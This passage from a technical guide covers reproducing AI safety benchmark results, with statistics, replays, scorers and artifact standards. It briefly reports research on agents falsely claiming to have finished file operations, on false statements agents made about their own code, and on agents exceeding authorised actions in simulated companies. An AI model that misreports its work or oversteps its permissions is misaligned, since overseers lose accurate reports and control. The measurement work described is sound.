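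Suppose an uninvolved colleague checks the invented package in a new container, and assume for simplicity that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The clone and the installation both work, but `pip freeze` lists newer libraries than the authors used, because the requirements don't specify versions. The newer libraries cause no problems today, but the colleague logs the missing versions as a risk.

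The replay produces 20 harmful answers instead of 24. The�answers haven't changed, so the fault must be in the scoring. The authors list their ignored files with `git clean -ndx` and find the correction file.

The rerun finds 22, or 11%, which looks almost right. But the saved evidence includes the identifier of the dataset version that the code downloaded, which is from March, two months after the authors' run. The authors had used the January version from their cache.

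They now fix one fault at a time, so that each change in the score has a single cause. After each fix, they push a new commit, and the colleague starts again with a new container and a new clone.

| Round | Change since the previous round | Replay | Rerun | What the colleague learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20 | 22 | The scoring lacks something, and the dataset is the wrong version |
| 2 | Dataset pinned to the January version | 20 | 30 | The model's new answers are more harmful than the saved ones, so the requests probably differ |
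| 3 | System prompt moved from .env to a released settings file | 20 | 20 | Only the scoring fault remains |
| 4 | Scorer's rules corrected | 24 | 24 | Both results now match |

Pinning the dataset was the right repair, even though it moved the rerun score from 22 to 30, further from the reported 24. In round 1, the easier March requests had offset most of the effect of the missing system prompt. A checker who accepted only repairs that brought the score closer to 24 would have unpinned the dataset.

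Starting each round from a new clone matters too. Suppose the query script skips requests that already have an answer. If the colleague had continued in the round 2 container, the script would have found all 200 answers and sent nothing to the model in round 3. The rerun would have given 30 again, and the authors would have concluded that adding the system prompt made no difference.

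## Deciding whether the reported results were reproduced

A fresh-clone check can succeed at four levels, from an installation that finishes to a new model run that gives about the reported score. Each level needs its own verdict, because success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next.

### Four levels of success

| Level | What success shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
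| The package installs | The declared software is available and its versions fit together | Everything about the benchmark itself |
| A small example runs | The code can get from a prompt to a score on this machine | The score, for example if failed requests count as harmless answers |
| Saved outputs give the reported scores and tables | The released scorer and analysis code turn the released answers into the paper's numbers | The prompts and settings that produced the answers, and the correctness of the labels |
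| New model runs give compatible scores | The released prompts and settings lead to a similar result | Differences too small to see through random variation, and errors that cancel |

Figures from different studies often refer to different levels. Chu and colleagues' testers stopped at the second level, while Angermeir and colleagues compared new runs with published results, which is the fourth.

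A package can pass the fourth level but fail the third, because faults that happen to cancel out in a rerun may not do so in a replay.

The third level is usually much faster to test. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that links each claim an AI agent makes to the evidence for it. Rechecking a saved run took 1.31 milliseconds, while executing the run again took 16.88 seconds.

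### Exact comparison for saved outputs

If the scorer is deterministic, a replay should give exactly the reported numbers, and any difference needs an explanation. Authors can automate the comparison by publishing a hash of every output file. The checker regenerates the files and runs `sha256sum -c SHA256SUMS`, which recomputes the hashes and lists each file that doesn't match.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for its benchmark of AI agents that try to speed up programs. One command reads the recorded measurements, repeats the statistical tests, redraws the figures and tables, and compares 54 files with their published hashes. The command needs neither a GPU nor access to a model.

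In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) studied how often AI agents wrongly report that they have finished copying or deleting files on a storage service. Their `make check` command verifies 779 recording files by hash and confirms that each group contains exactly the expected files. It then regenerates 13 outputs and compares them byte for byte with the released copies. The whole check takes seconds. If an output differs, the command prints the difference, which helps a checker more than only reporting a mismatch.

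Orzechowski and colleagues write in the paper that every reported number regenerates exactly, but their description of the package lists two exceptions. One result depends on the authors' judgements, which the package doesn't include, and one count covers only the recordings in the package. So even when all 13 outputs match, the checker has to compare them with the numbers printed in the paper.

Exact comparison can be too strict, because a figure file may record the time of its creation and different processors may round differently. The check in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting failures by AI agents, allows a difference of up to 0.005 in four values, all from detectors that use neural networks, and compares everything else exactly. Applying the same tolerance to every value would risk missing real errors. In the invented package, one wrong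 label among 200 changes the rate by exactly 0.005, which is within the tolerance.

Saved outputs can also help a checker test the prompts without querying the model. An ordinary replay sends no prompts, but Orzechowski and colleagues saved the full prompt with every trial. One of their tests rebuilds the prompts for 168 trials from the released code and compares them byte for byte with the saved ones. If the invented package had included saved prompts, the same test would show that the released code leaves out the system prompt.

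### Errors that a matching hash preserves

A matching hash shows only that the replay produced the same bytes as before. If the recorded data are wrong, the replay will reproduce the wrong results and the hash will still match.

*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) compared what coding agents cost with and without instructions to specify and verify their code. Hickey later corrected two kinds of error. One affected three cost ratios in the text, which were slightly off because Hickey had calculated them from rounded medians. For example, one ratio appeared as 8.27 instead of 8.29. Anyone who recalculated the ratios from the full data would find this error.

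The other error was in the data. For Gemini models, the program that counted tokens read each agent's main conversation but not those of the sub-agents it started. The undercount was largest for the agents with the extra instructions, so their method looked cheaper than it was. A replay from those token counts would have matched the published ratios, so finding such an error takes an independent measurement, such as the provider's bill or, in a safety benchmark, a sample of answers read by a person.

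Hu and colleagues demonstrated the same limit deliberately. They tampered with records in 144 trials, for example by changing a quotation or reordering events, and their checks rejected every one. They also tried 16 claims designed to get past a simple rule that looks for shared words between a claim and its source, and the system accepted all 16. They therefore give separate verdicts on whether a record is intact and whether the evidence supports the claim. A checker should likewise report separately on whether the files match and whether the labels are right.

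### Planting a wrong value

A check that can never fail looks the same as one that passes for good reasons. Hickey found a guard comparing two hashes that could never be equal, so the code silently used a fallback in all 78 recorded cases. Another program was supposed to enforce a token limit, but it crashed, and the surrounding script turned the crash into a count of zero.

For the main set of experiments in SaltBench, Hickey supplies programs that recalculate every headline figure and must report a failure when someone plants a wrong value. A checker can do the same with a copy of the invented package in a few minutes:

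- Replace one harmful saved answer with a refusal.
- Change the expected count from 24 to 25.
- Delete one of the 200 answers.
- Add a file of extra answers that the scorer will read.

The check should fail each time and pass again on an untouched copy of a working package. `sha256sum -c` alone would miss an added file because it checks only the files on its list, so it is useful that Orzechowski and colleagues also check for exactly the expected set of files.

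A check also needs a case with a known correct answer. An early version of the scoring program in CatchBench reported that six control methods had all failed. Zhao and colleagues had also included an "oracle", a method designed to find the right answer every time, and it scored zero too because the program had accidentally removed the right answer from the options. Without the oracle, they might have blamed the data for the failures.

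Planted errors test a check only where someone puts them. Hickey describes a search of the project's files that found a test item but missed a real document, because the document was in an online copy of the repository and had not been fetched to the local copy. The checker should therefore list the files and numbers that each check covers.

### Comparing a new run with the reported score

A rerun produces new answers, so the checker can no longer expect an exact match. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluation scores, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Budanaz and colleagues measured this variation by giving a model the same task 20 times. On one task, Qwen3.8-27B's programs ranged from about half the baseline speed to 100 times that speed. At a temperature of 0, they still ranged from 1.8 to 11 times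 the baseline speed.

Suppose the checker of the invented package has pinned the January dataset, as in round 2, but the model's answers now vary from run to run. In the rerun, the model gives harmful answers to 34 of the 200 requests (17%), compared with the reported 24 (12%).

The simplest test treats the two runs as separate samples. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

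SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. Here it is

√(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.17 × 0.83/200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

Dividing the 5-point difference by 3.5 gives a z-score of about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general form of this calculation and describes the normal approximation behind it as suitable for more than about 100 questions.

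This test does not account for both runs having used the same requests. Some requests nearly always get a harmful answer and others almost never do, and this affects both runs alike. Comparing the runs request by request removes that variation, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired method wherever it is feasible.

In the example, 178 requests get the same label in both runs, 16 change from harmless to harmful, and 6 change from harmful to harmless. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the paired standard error as the standard deviation of the per-request differences divided by the square root of the number of requests. This comes to 2.3 points instead of 3.5.

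With so few changed labels, an exact test is safer than an approximation. McNemar's exact test, which Budanaz and colleagues use to compare how many tasks agents solve, uses only the 22 requests whose label changed. If the two runs had the same underlying harmful-answer rate, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would then be about 0.052. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(6, 22).pvalue` computes this.

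The normal approximation with the paired standard error gives a p-value of about 0.03, so two defensible tests give p-values on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The checker should choose the test before seeing the data and treat a result this close to the threshold as inconclusive. The rerun also provides no evidence about what caused the gap.

All these tests assume the requests are independent. If the package had 50 requests in four wordings each, the answers to different wordings of the same request would tend to agree, and the ordinary standard error would usually be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) handles this by treating each question, with all its wordings, as one unit. The same problem arises when a checker sends each request several times and counts every answer as a new item. *evalci* warns that correct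 standard errors can then be more than three times the ordinary ones.

### Why the replay should come first

The checker now replays the saved answers and, as in round 1, finds 20 harmful ones instead of 24. Comparing the labels one by one shows that ten differ, and these are the ten in the authors' unreleased correction file.

This result needs no significance test, since even one different label would have shown that something was missing.

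The reported count of 24 includes the corrections, but the rerun's count of 34 doesn't, so comparing them mixes a change in scoring with a change in the answers. The missing corrections can't explain the rise, because leaving them out lowered the count for the saved answers. A fair comparison uses the released scorer for both sets, which gives 20 for the saved answers and 34 for the rerun.

The unpaired z-score is now about 2.1. For the paired test, suppose that eight of the ten requests in the correction file get the same label in the rerun as in the replay. Then 15 requests have changed from harmless to harmful and one has changed the other way, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.0005. The comparison was inconclusive before, but it now gives strong evidence that the new answers are more harmful than the saved ones. The checker can now look for a cause in the prompts, the settings or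 the model.

The checker would have avoided the misleading comparison of 24 with 34 by starting with the replay. If a replay matches, the scorer is unlikely to have caused a later gap in the rerun, unless the scorer is a model or can't handle some of the new answers.

### Finding no difference is not finding agreement

Suppose that after the repairs a rerun gives 27 harmful answers, and the statistical test finds no significant difference from the reported 24. The package may reproduce the score, or the test may be too weak to detect a real difference.

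Hickey got a result of this kind when testing whether agents told to explain their code in writing made more false statements about it. Those agents made 39 false statements in 915 sentences, and the other agents made none in 39 (p = 0.19). Even if both groups made false statements at the same rate, we would expect fewer than two in the second group's 39 sentences. Hickey calls the result "a failure to find and not a finding of equal truthfulness".

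Before the rerun, the checker has to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference between the reported and rerun results that would not matter. After the rerun, the checker calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims agreement only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

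Budanaz and colleagues use this method to sort comparisons into "different", "equivalent" and "inconclusive". Of their 48 speed comparisons, 6 were different, 5 were equivalent and 37 were inconclusive. With significance tests alone, a reader could easily have taken all 42 equivalent and inconclusive comparisons to show no effect.

They set the margin at 10 percentage points for the share of tasks solved, which was often above 90%. That margin would be much too wide for the invented package, because true rates of 3% and 21% would both count as equivalent to 12%. Even the faulty rerun with 34 harmful answers would pass, since the 90% interval for the difference, based on the paired standard error, runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points.

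The paper's main claim is a better guide to how large a margin to allow. If the paper reports 12% for one model and 20% for a second, and concludes that the first is safer, a rise of 8 points in the first model's rate would erase the difference, so a margin of 5 points might be reasonable.

The checker should also work out in advance whether the rerun could meet the margin. If about 22 labels change by chance between two runs, the 90% interval extends about 3.9 points on each side of the observed difference. With a 5-point margin, the rerun could pass only if it found between 22 and 26 harmful answers, so its count of 27 would be inconclusive.

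If the checker made five runs, the interval would narrow to about 3.0 points on each side, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the authors' single run. If the authors had also saved five runs, the interval would narrow to 1.7 points on each side. This is a good reason for authors to publish several runs of at least one model.

The comparison itself needs testing. To test a method for measuring whether changes to a model alter its safety behaviour, Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then tests models trained on known proportions of harmful advice to see how large a change the method can detect. A checker could similarly run the repaired package twice without changes, and then once with the system prompt removed. If the comparison can't detect the missing prompt, a pass is weak evidence that the results were reproduced.

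The checker should compare results for each category of request as well as the total. In Kaplan's experiments, the changes were concentrated in certain behaviours, and an overall score would not have shown them.

### Changed models and withheld outputs

When a provider has changed or withdrawn a hosted model, nobody can test the reported score by running that model again. Orzechowski and colleagues go further and call any new run of their study "a new experiment, not a reproduction", partly because the model's answers vary. That seems too strict for a model whose files are pinned, since a checker can allow for random variation. Budanaz and colleagues expect a rerun to give different individual results but to reproduce their paired confidence intervals.

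If the hosted model has changed, the checker should report whether the replay reproduced the original score and mark the fourth level as untestable. The checker can also report a score from the current model alongside this, as a new result, with the full model name, date and settings.

Safety benchmark authors may also have good reasons to withhold raw answers, which can contain dangerous instructions or private data. If they published only the 200 final labels, anyone could count the 24 harmful answers, but the invented package's main fault would stay hidden because the final labels already include the ten corrections. Publishing the scorer's original labels next to the final ones would expose the corrections without revealing any answers.

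The authors can also publish a hash of each withheld answer and give a trusted checker private access to the answers. The hashes let the checker confirm that these are the answers the authors committed to. The checker's report should distinguish what anyone can verify using the labels from what only someone with access can verify using the answers.

Zhao and colleagues state such limits for CatchBench. They removed the task descriptions from 1,187 records because some contained contact details. Outsiders can still rescore an AI judge's saved predictions, but they can't rebuild the prompts that produced them. Zhao and colleagues also disclose that the descriptions are still accessible in the repository's history, because earlier public versions included them. Authors who want to withhold dangerous answers therefore have to remove them before the first public commit.

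## What checks in clean environments have found and missed

Zhao and Lin had an uninvolved AI agent test their safety benchmark, DEPUTYBENCH, from a clean container, and the agent ran into 11 obstacles. By other means, they found a more serious fault in the original scorer, which did not check for harm in most of the legitimate tasks. Running the scorer in a clean container would not have revealed this fault, because it would have given the same scores on any machine. Studies of general software benchmarks, which cover many more cases, also show that clean environments don't reveal faults that are the same on every machine.

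### A safety benchmark in a clean container

Cloning failed first, because a commit was missing. Version 1.3 of the package came as an incremental Git bundle, which contains only the commits added after some earlier point. The machine that produced the bundle must have had the missing commit, so cloning would probably have worked there.

Once it had the missing commit, the agent built new images for the simulated companies' services and replayed six sampled tasks. It used reference trajectories, which are sequences of actions written in advance, each with an expected score. All 108 trajectories matched the expected scores, the stored scores, and the recorded numbers of tool calls and audit entries. Comparing the counts can catch a run that skips a step but still ends with the right score. The agent also recalculated 5,625 values from the earlier results, and they all matched.

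Each replay repeated the actions in the simulated company, so it tested the services as well as the scorer. But the actions were prewritten and the tested models made no decisions, so the check gives no evidence on whether new runs of the paper's 12 models would produce similar scores.

Zhao and Lin then repaired the package. Version 2.0 has a complete repository bundle with nine named snapshots, lockfiles for Python 3.13, a Docker setup, checksums, and commands for replaying trajectories and rebuilding tables. Installing the images and libraries requires about 10 GB of disk space and an internet connection, and it can still fail if a download is no longer available.

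The repair created a new problem for outside checkers. Zhao and Lin removed some material from the snapshots before packaging them, which changed the commit hashes, and the package does not include the list that matches the new hashes to the original ones. Outsiders can therefore confirm that they have the packaged code, but not that it corresponds to the code Zhao and Lin froze before running the models.

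Zhao and Lin don't count the exercise as an unaided success or a third-party replication. In November 2026 the package was still internal, with no public address to clone from. They had not decided on its licence or where to host the raw logs.

### Reproducible but not valid

Running a test in a clean environment helps show that it is reproducible, but does very little to show that it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

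DEPUTYBENCH pairs its suspicious tasks with legitimate twins. An agent can still cause harm in a twin, for example by making the permitted payment and then taking an unauthorised action. The original scorer didn't check for harm in 121 of the 188 twins, so an agent that caused harm in one of them could still get full marks.

Replays did not reveal this, because they repeat the original scoring and so omit any check it lacked. All 750 reference trajectories for the original tasks gave the expected results, and the original scorer reproduced all 20,022 archived scores.

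A separate AI process wrote 541 counterexamples, cases designed to expose the scorer's mistakes. Zhao and Lin used 257 of them to improve the scorer and kept the other 284 hidden until they had finished revising it. The original scorer got 178 of the hidden cases right (63%), and the revised one got 266 right (94%). The largest improvement was in cases where an agent finishes its work and then oversteps. The original scorer got 4 of those 47 cases right, and the revised one got 41.

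The revised scorer still misses 12 of the 170 harmful cases and flags 5 of the 114 harmless ones. It also can't detect when a script leaks a secret by printing it.

The revision affected the published results much less than these figures suggest, changing the harm label of 86 of the 20,022 archived runs (0.4%). The counterexamples target weak points in the scorer that the tested models seldom triggered. This is reassuring about the old scores, but without the revision, a new model that oversteps more often could have done so unnoticed.

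A task can also be invalid because nobody could solve it properly. Before freezing the benchmark, reviewers examined 53 runs in which two strong models had failed to complete a legitimate task. They concluded that the task was at fault in 35 of those runs, usually because the agent had no way to look up an approval amount or limit. After repairs, three models completed the 16 affected twins in 45 of 48 runs. A replay could easily miss this defect, because a prewritten trajectory can approve a payment without looking up the limit.

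### A replay after every stage

*BenchMeUp* reports the most faults found in fresh containers. Its AI agents built test items for four kinds of software task: repairing bugs, writing tests that reproduce reported problems, tuning compiler settings, and fixing warnings from a code-analysis tool.

An agent builds each item in stages. For a bug repair, it installs the project, separates the developers' fix from the test that exposes the bug, builds the buggy and fixed versions, and writes scripts to test them. The system replays every stage before the agent can continue:

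1. It copies the agent's files into a fresh container.
2. It runs the setup and the checks for that stage, and compares the outcomes with those in a shared plan. For example, the test must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one.
3. It repeats the checks from earlier stages, in case a later change broke something.
4. If a check fails, it sends the failure back to the agent, which revises the files and tries again. After a set number of attempts, the system drops the item.

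After an item passes every stage, the system packages it and tests it again in a fresh container, this time using the commands that users will type.

The agents tried 332 candidates, finished 198 and dropped 134. Of the finished items, 108 had failed at least one replay, for a total of 170 failures.

| Cause of the failed replay | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The build relied on something left in the agent's container | 82 | 48% |
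| A test script failed in the fresh container | 47 | 28% |
| Other causes | 41 | 24% |

At least 48% of the failures therefore came from hidden local state. The true share may be higher, because a test script can also fail when something it needs was left on the old machine.

The share of items with a failed replay (55%) is not comparable to Chu and colleagues' finding that half of the safety packages with code ran unmodified. The failed replays involved unfinished drafts by AI agents, and some of the agents might have fixed the faults later anyway. The count also leaves out the 134 dropped candidates, which may have failed more often.

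### What the replays missed

*BenchMeUp* then checked all 198 finished items against seven criteria, and 180 (91%) met them all. It applied the criteria in order, so each of the other 18 items counts only under the first criterion it failed.

| Criterion | Items that failed it first |
|---|---|
| Comes from a real source | 1 |
| Meets the selection rules in the written description | 9 |
| Is unique, has all its files, and builds | 0 |
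| Has commands that run | 2 |
| Gives the expected outcome | 6 |

The best evidence for the replays is that every item that met the selection rules also had all its files and could be built. A fresh container is good at testing both.

Ten of the 18 failures were about where an item came from. Most of the items that broke the selection rules came from projects with fewer than the 20 merged pull requests (accepted code contributions) that the description required, which doesn't prevent an item from running perfectly in any container.

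The six wrong outcomes are more surprising, since the replays were supposed to check outcomes. In the problem-reproduction items, for instance, the test should have failed before the developers' change and passed after it, but it did not. The developers attributed these failures to how the agents interpreted the description. The agents wrote both the items and the checks, so a misunderstanding could affect both, and the two would still agree in the replay.

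The developers found other faults when they inspected 40 items by hand. They judged 37 to be valid examples of their task. In two of the others, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original report. In the third, the test covered a helper function unrelated to the problem.

Six of the 40 also had a defect in the combined command that decides whether a submission is correct. It accepted patches that marked the failing test as "skipped", because no test then failed. The basic test command correctly reported that no test had run. A safety scorer has the same defect if it counts an error message as a harmless answer.

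Seven of the 196 packaged items didn't work with the existing repair and testing tools that the developers tried on them. Some had passed their last test in a fresh container but broke after construction because of outside changes, such as deleted build files or an incompatible version of pip. The developers suggest saving the containers, which would keep the installed software but not anything an item downloads during a run.

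### Three other designs

Three other systems use clean environments at different points and for different purposes, but none is a safety benchmark. Li and colleagues' HerAgent sets up software projects, and *FACET* generates tasks for command-line agents. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for personal assistants that use real calendars, email, notes and files.

| Source | What happens in the clean environment | Condition for passing |
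|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The saved setup scripts run once more at the end | The system's own checks succeed |
| *FACET* | The tests run in one container on the untouched task, and in another after the reference solution | The tests fail on the untouched task and pass on the solved one |
| Liang and colleagues | A checking agent builds the starting environment twice | Snapshots of the two builds match |

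HerAgent's final replay rejected nothing in the main test of the full system, probably because HerAgent had already done many smaller replays. It reruns each repaired group of commands from the last saved container state before accepting the repair. *BootstrapAgent* has a similar final replay, but it makes quick repairs in a reused container and returns to repairing if the final replay fails.

Of HerAgent's 54 projects, 52 passed the replay but only 49 passed the dataset's own test. The three that passed only the replay could be rebuilt from their scripts but weren't good enough to use. HerAgent's language model wrote the replay's checks, which were evidently easier than the dataset's test. In a variant that rewrote a failed group of commands from scratch instead of repairing it, 49 projects passed the replay but only 40 passed the dataset's test.

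*FACET* guards against tests that pass whatever the agent does, which the other two designs can miss. The system runs the tests on the untouched task, where they should fail, and then on the solved task in a separate container, so that the first trial can't affect the second. After every repair, it rebuilds everything and repeats both trials, for up to five rounds. Of 7,446 tasks, 2,856 (38%) were valid at the first attempt, 3,222 became valid after repairs, and the system discarded the remaining 1,368.

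A weak test may accept a partly solved task as well as an untouched one. In a comparison of ways to generate tasks, the developers tried a method that wrote the instructions, solution and tests all at once. They had incomplete solutions for 95 of its 96 tasks, and the tests for nine of those tasks accepted an incomplete solution. They had incomplete solutions for only 7 of the 99 tasks from the system's usual method, so the comparison can't show whether that method produces fewer weak tests.

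A safety benchmark can use the same idea by replaying one harmful and one compliant trajectory for each task. Zhao and Lin did this for a later set of tasks, and all 696 trajectories gave the expected result. This confirms that the scorer distinguishes clear violations from compliant behavior in every task, though their counterexamples show that it can still miss subtler violations.

The double build in Liang and colleagues' system only tests whether the setup instructions produce the same starting point each time. It compares files by hash, but it compares notes only by title, reminders only by name, and email only by the number of messages of certain kinds. Two builds could therefore match even if a note had the right title but the wrong text. Comparing two builds made close together also can't reveal later changes in outside software or a mistake that both builds share.

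The rebuild is also only one of four checks that contribute to a weighted score out of 100. A task needs more than 80 to be accepted, so depending on the weights, it might get in despite a mismatch. Making the rebuild a requirement would be safer, since a good score for difficulty doesn't make up for an unstable starting point.

The double build also checks only the finished tasks, not the system that writes them. The published prompt for the task-writing agent refers to an example folder and a template folder by absolute paths in `/Users/three/Desktop`, a directory on somebody's Mac. Anyone who reuses the prompt will need to supply both folders or change the paths.

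### How much the clean step adds

None of these studies ran the same system with and without its clean step, so none isolates what that step contributes. Li and colleagues come closest, but both versions of their system kept the final replay and differed only in whether they saved repairs. In the variant that repaired setups in the working container without saving the repairs, the replay exposed 16 setups, out of 54 projects, that would otherwise have looked finished. In the full system, which saved them, the replay had nothing left to catch. A clean replay therefore matters a great deal when repairs go unrecorded.

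*BenchMeUp* compares its own construction agents with Codex, a general coding agent, using the same descriptions and the same language model for both. Of Codex's 200 items, 10 met all seven criteria, compared with 180 of the construction agents' 198. Among the items that had met the first four criteria, which include having all their files, 30 of Codex's 91 could be built, compared with all 188 of the construction agents' items.

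The replays probably explain much of the difference in building, because they test building directly. But they can't explain the whole result, because the system also had explicit search rules, a shared construction plan, a step for removing duplicates, and a stronger model for searching and planning. It also cost $0.79 per item, compared with $0.07 for Codex.

The repair figures for *FACET* are even harder to interpret, because a task could fail its first validation due to leftover state, a wrong solution, or parts that didn't fit together. In a smaller trial of the system's usual method, 53 tasks failed at first, and about 20 had a mismatch between parts such as the solution and the tests. Most of those 20 or so would probably have failed in a used container too. Liang and colleagues report that human reviewers excluded 6 of 46 candidate tasks, but give no separate count of tasks that failed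 the double build.

Measuring directly what a fresh-container check catches and misses would not be difficult. Researchers could let agents build a set of items and record which ones pass in the agent's own container and which pass in a fresh one. They could then run every item on a third machine and compare it with its source. The check catches the items that pass only in the agent's container, and human reviewers would still have to find the invalid items that pass in both.

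## Standards for accepting a release and keeping it runnable

Conferences, standards bodies and public registers set rules for benchmark releases, but most rules concern what the authors supply, not whether it works. Reviewers at some conferences run the code, though sometimes on the authors' own machine, where hidden local state can help it pass.

### ACM's badges

Many computing conferences review a paper's artifacts (its code, data and other digital materials) under ACM's badge policy. ACM leaves conferences free to offer this review or not, and recommends that they give authors the same choice. sysartifacts' *Badges*, a page for authors at systems conferences, gives the current definitions of three badges:

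- Artifacts Available: the materials are in a public archive, with a link and a unique identifier.
- Artifacts Evaluated – Functional: the materials are "documented, consistent, complete, exercisable" and include evidence of verification and validation.
- Results Reproduced: people other than the authors obtained the paper's main results, partly with the authors' materials.

ACM's Available badge doesn't require anyone to run anything. In its notes on the policy, ACM allows the badge for something as simple as the data behind a figure. For the Functional badge, "complete" means that the package includes all relevant components as far as possible, and "exercisable" means that its scripts run successfully and its data is accessible. These notes come from the first version of the policy, but the only definitions ACM changed in the current version are those of "reproduced" and "replicated", which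 it swapped.

The invented package could probably earn all three badges without its correction file. Its scoring script would still run, but it would print 20 harmful answers instead of 24. For ACM's Reproduced badge, the results have to agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. If the paper claims that this model, at 12%, is safer than another at 20%, a result of 10% still supports the claim. A replay should give exactly 24, so that tolerance is too loose for it.

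A paper can have one ACM badge without the others. The materials behind a Functional badge don't have to be public, so a later reader may have nothing to clone. Each conference designs its own review procedure, and ACM asks conferences to link every badge to a short explanation of that procedure. The explanation is worth reading before relying on a badge.

### Artifact review at security conferences

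USENIX Security, a leading security conference, made part of the review compulsory in 2026. Under its *Submission instructions*, authors of accepted papers must put their materials in a permanent archive such as Zenodo before the final version of the paper is due. A GitHub repository doesn't count, because its owner can change or delete it. If the materials fail this check, the conference withdraws its acceptance. Authors who can't share something must justify this when they first submit.

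The code is run in a second, optional phase. Authors who want the Functional or Reproduced badge write an appendix, usually up to three pages long, that lists the hardware and software requirements, the paper's major claims, and how to reproduce each claim. A checker needs nearly the same information to state the claim before a fresh-clone check.

The review differs from a fresh-clone check. Reviewers and authors discuss problems for about four weeks while the authors improve the package, so a badge shows that the package worked by the end, with the authors' help. The authors may also give reviewers a virtual machine or remote access to their own or rented hardware. A reviewer who logs in to the authors' server could find the correction file, the .env file and the old dataset in place.

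Authors then have about a week to make final changes before they archive the package. The instructions don't include another run after those changes, so the archived version could differ from the one the reviewers tested. USENIX Security also recommends that authors who seek the higher badges cite a "concept" DOI, a permanent link that leads to the newest version. Someone who follows it later may get code newer than the paper, so they should record which version they used.

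Other security conferences follow a similar procedure. Under the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process*, reviewers use the authors' instructions as guides, and at least one author must be reachable throughout. At PETS, a conference on privacy technology, researchers with long experiments supply a simplified version as well as the full one, according to secartifacts, a website about these reviews. The simplified version might use a smaller dataset or fewer iterations. A Reproduced badge can therefore be based on the simplified version.

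Fewer packages earn the Reproduced badge than the others. secartifacts' *Results* for NDSS 2026, another security conference, lists 114 evaluated packages, of which 112 got the Available badge, 97 the Functional badge and 70 (61%) the Reproduced badge. For the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, secartifacts lists 56 Available, 46 Functional and 37 Reproduced badges. Authors at the IEEE symposium choose which badges to apply for, so a missing badge there doesn't always mean the package failed.

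Even packages with the Reproduced badge can be hard to use later. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026) examined 97 of them from two conferences. About 12% were incomplete or impossible to find, and 27% of the complete ones needed resources that are hard to get. Together with Angermeir and colleagues' finding about Reusable badges, this suggests that people should read a badge as a record that the package worked for certain reviewers at a certain time.

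### The NeurIPS rules for benchmark papers

AI benchmark developers are more likely to submit their work to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference with a separate track for evaluations and datasets. The NeurIPS 2026 call for papers requires code at submission if the main contribution is reusable and executable, such as a benchmark suite or an evaluation environment. Papers whose contribution is an analysis or a method may leave the code out if they give enough detail for reviewers to assess the claims.

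NeurIPS requires code to be "documented and executable", and reviewers must be able to get it without asking the authors. The conference can reject a paper without review for breaking these rules. However, it doesn't instruct reviewers to run the code, and its call for papers doesn't mention a clean environment, a lockfile or a commit identifier. A reviewer with several papers to assess may well only read the repository.

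Reviewers may see a different version of the code from the one the public gets. Review is now anonymous on both sides by default, so most authors submit a copy of the code with identifying details removed. They have to publish the code by the deadline for the final paper, but the call doesn't require anyone to compare the two versions. Removing names from paths and settings files, or restoring them later, can easily break the code.

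NeurIPS has more detailed rules for data. New datasets should be on a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, and authors must describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable format. Authors must also provide a small sample of any dataset over 4 GB. Reviewers will see a flag on any dataset submission without the required responsible-AI information (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Authors can use an online validator to check that the Croissant file is complete and correctly formatted, but it doesn't check whether the benchmark's code loads the right version of the data.

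NeurIPS doesn't require dataset hosting if the contribution is an executable environment instead of a fixed dataset. Many agent benchmarks are executable environments, and these also have the most software that can break.

The track does offer one remedy for the weak incentives that Chu and colleagues describe. It accepts papers that reproduce, audit or stress-test earlier evaluations, so someone who spends weeks checking other people's benchmarks can now publish the results.

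### NIST's draft and the guide built on it

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. They cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, and are mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST doesn't review packages under the draft, so a benchmark can't pass or fail it. The centre responsible, CAISI, now appears as CAISSI in reports such as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

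A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in July 2026. For evaluation code, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends consistent version numbers, separate modules and clear documentation, and refers readers to NIST's draft for details. It also gives advice on running evaluations:

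- Keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of any model that judges the answers.
- Record the model's version and provider, the commit hash of the code, and all settings and prompt templates.
- Label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test.
- Start with small runs to catch faults before paying for a full one.

Logs of the full inputs would expose the invented package's missing system prompt, though not necessarily its correction file.

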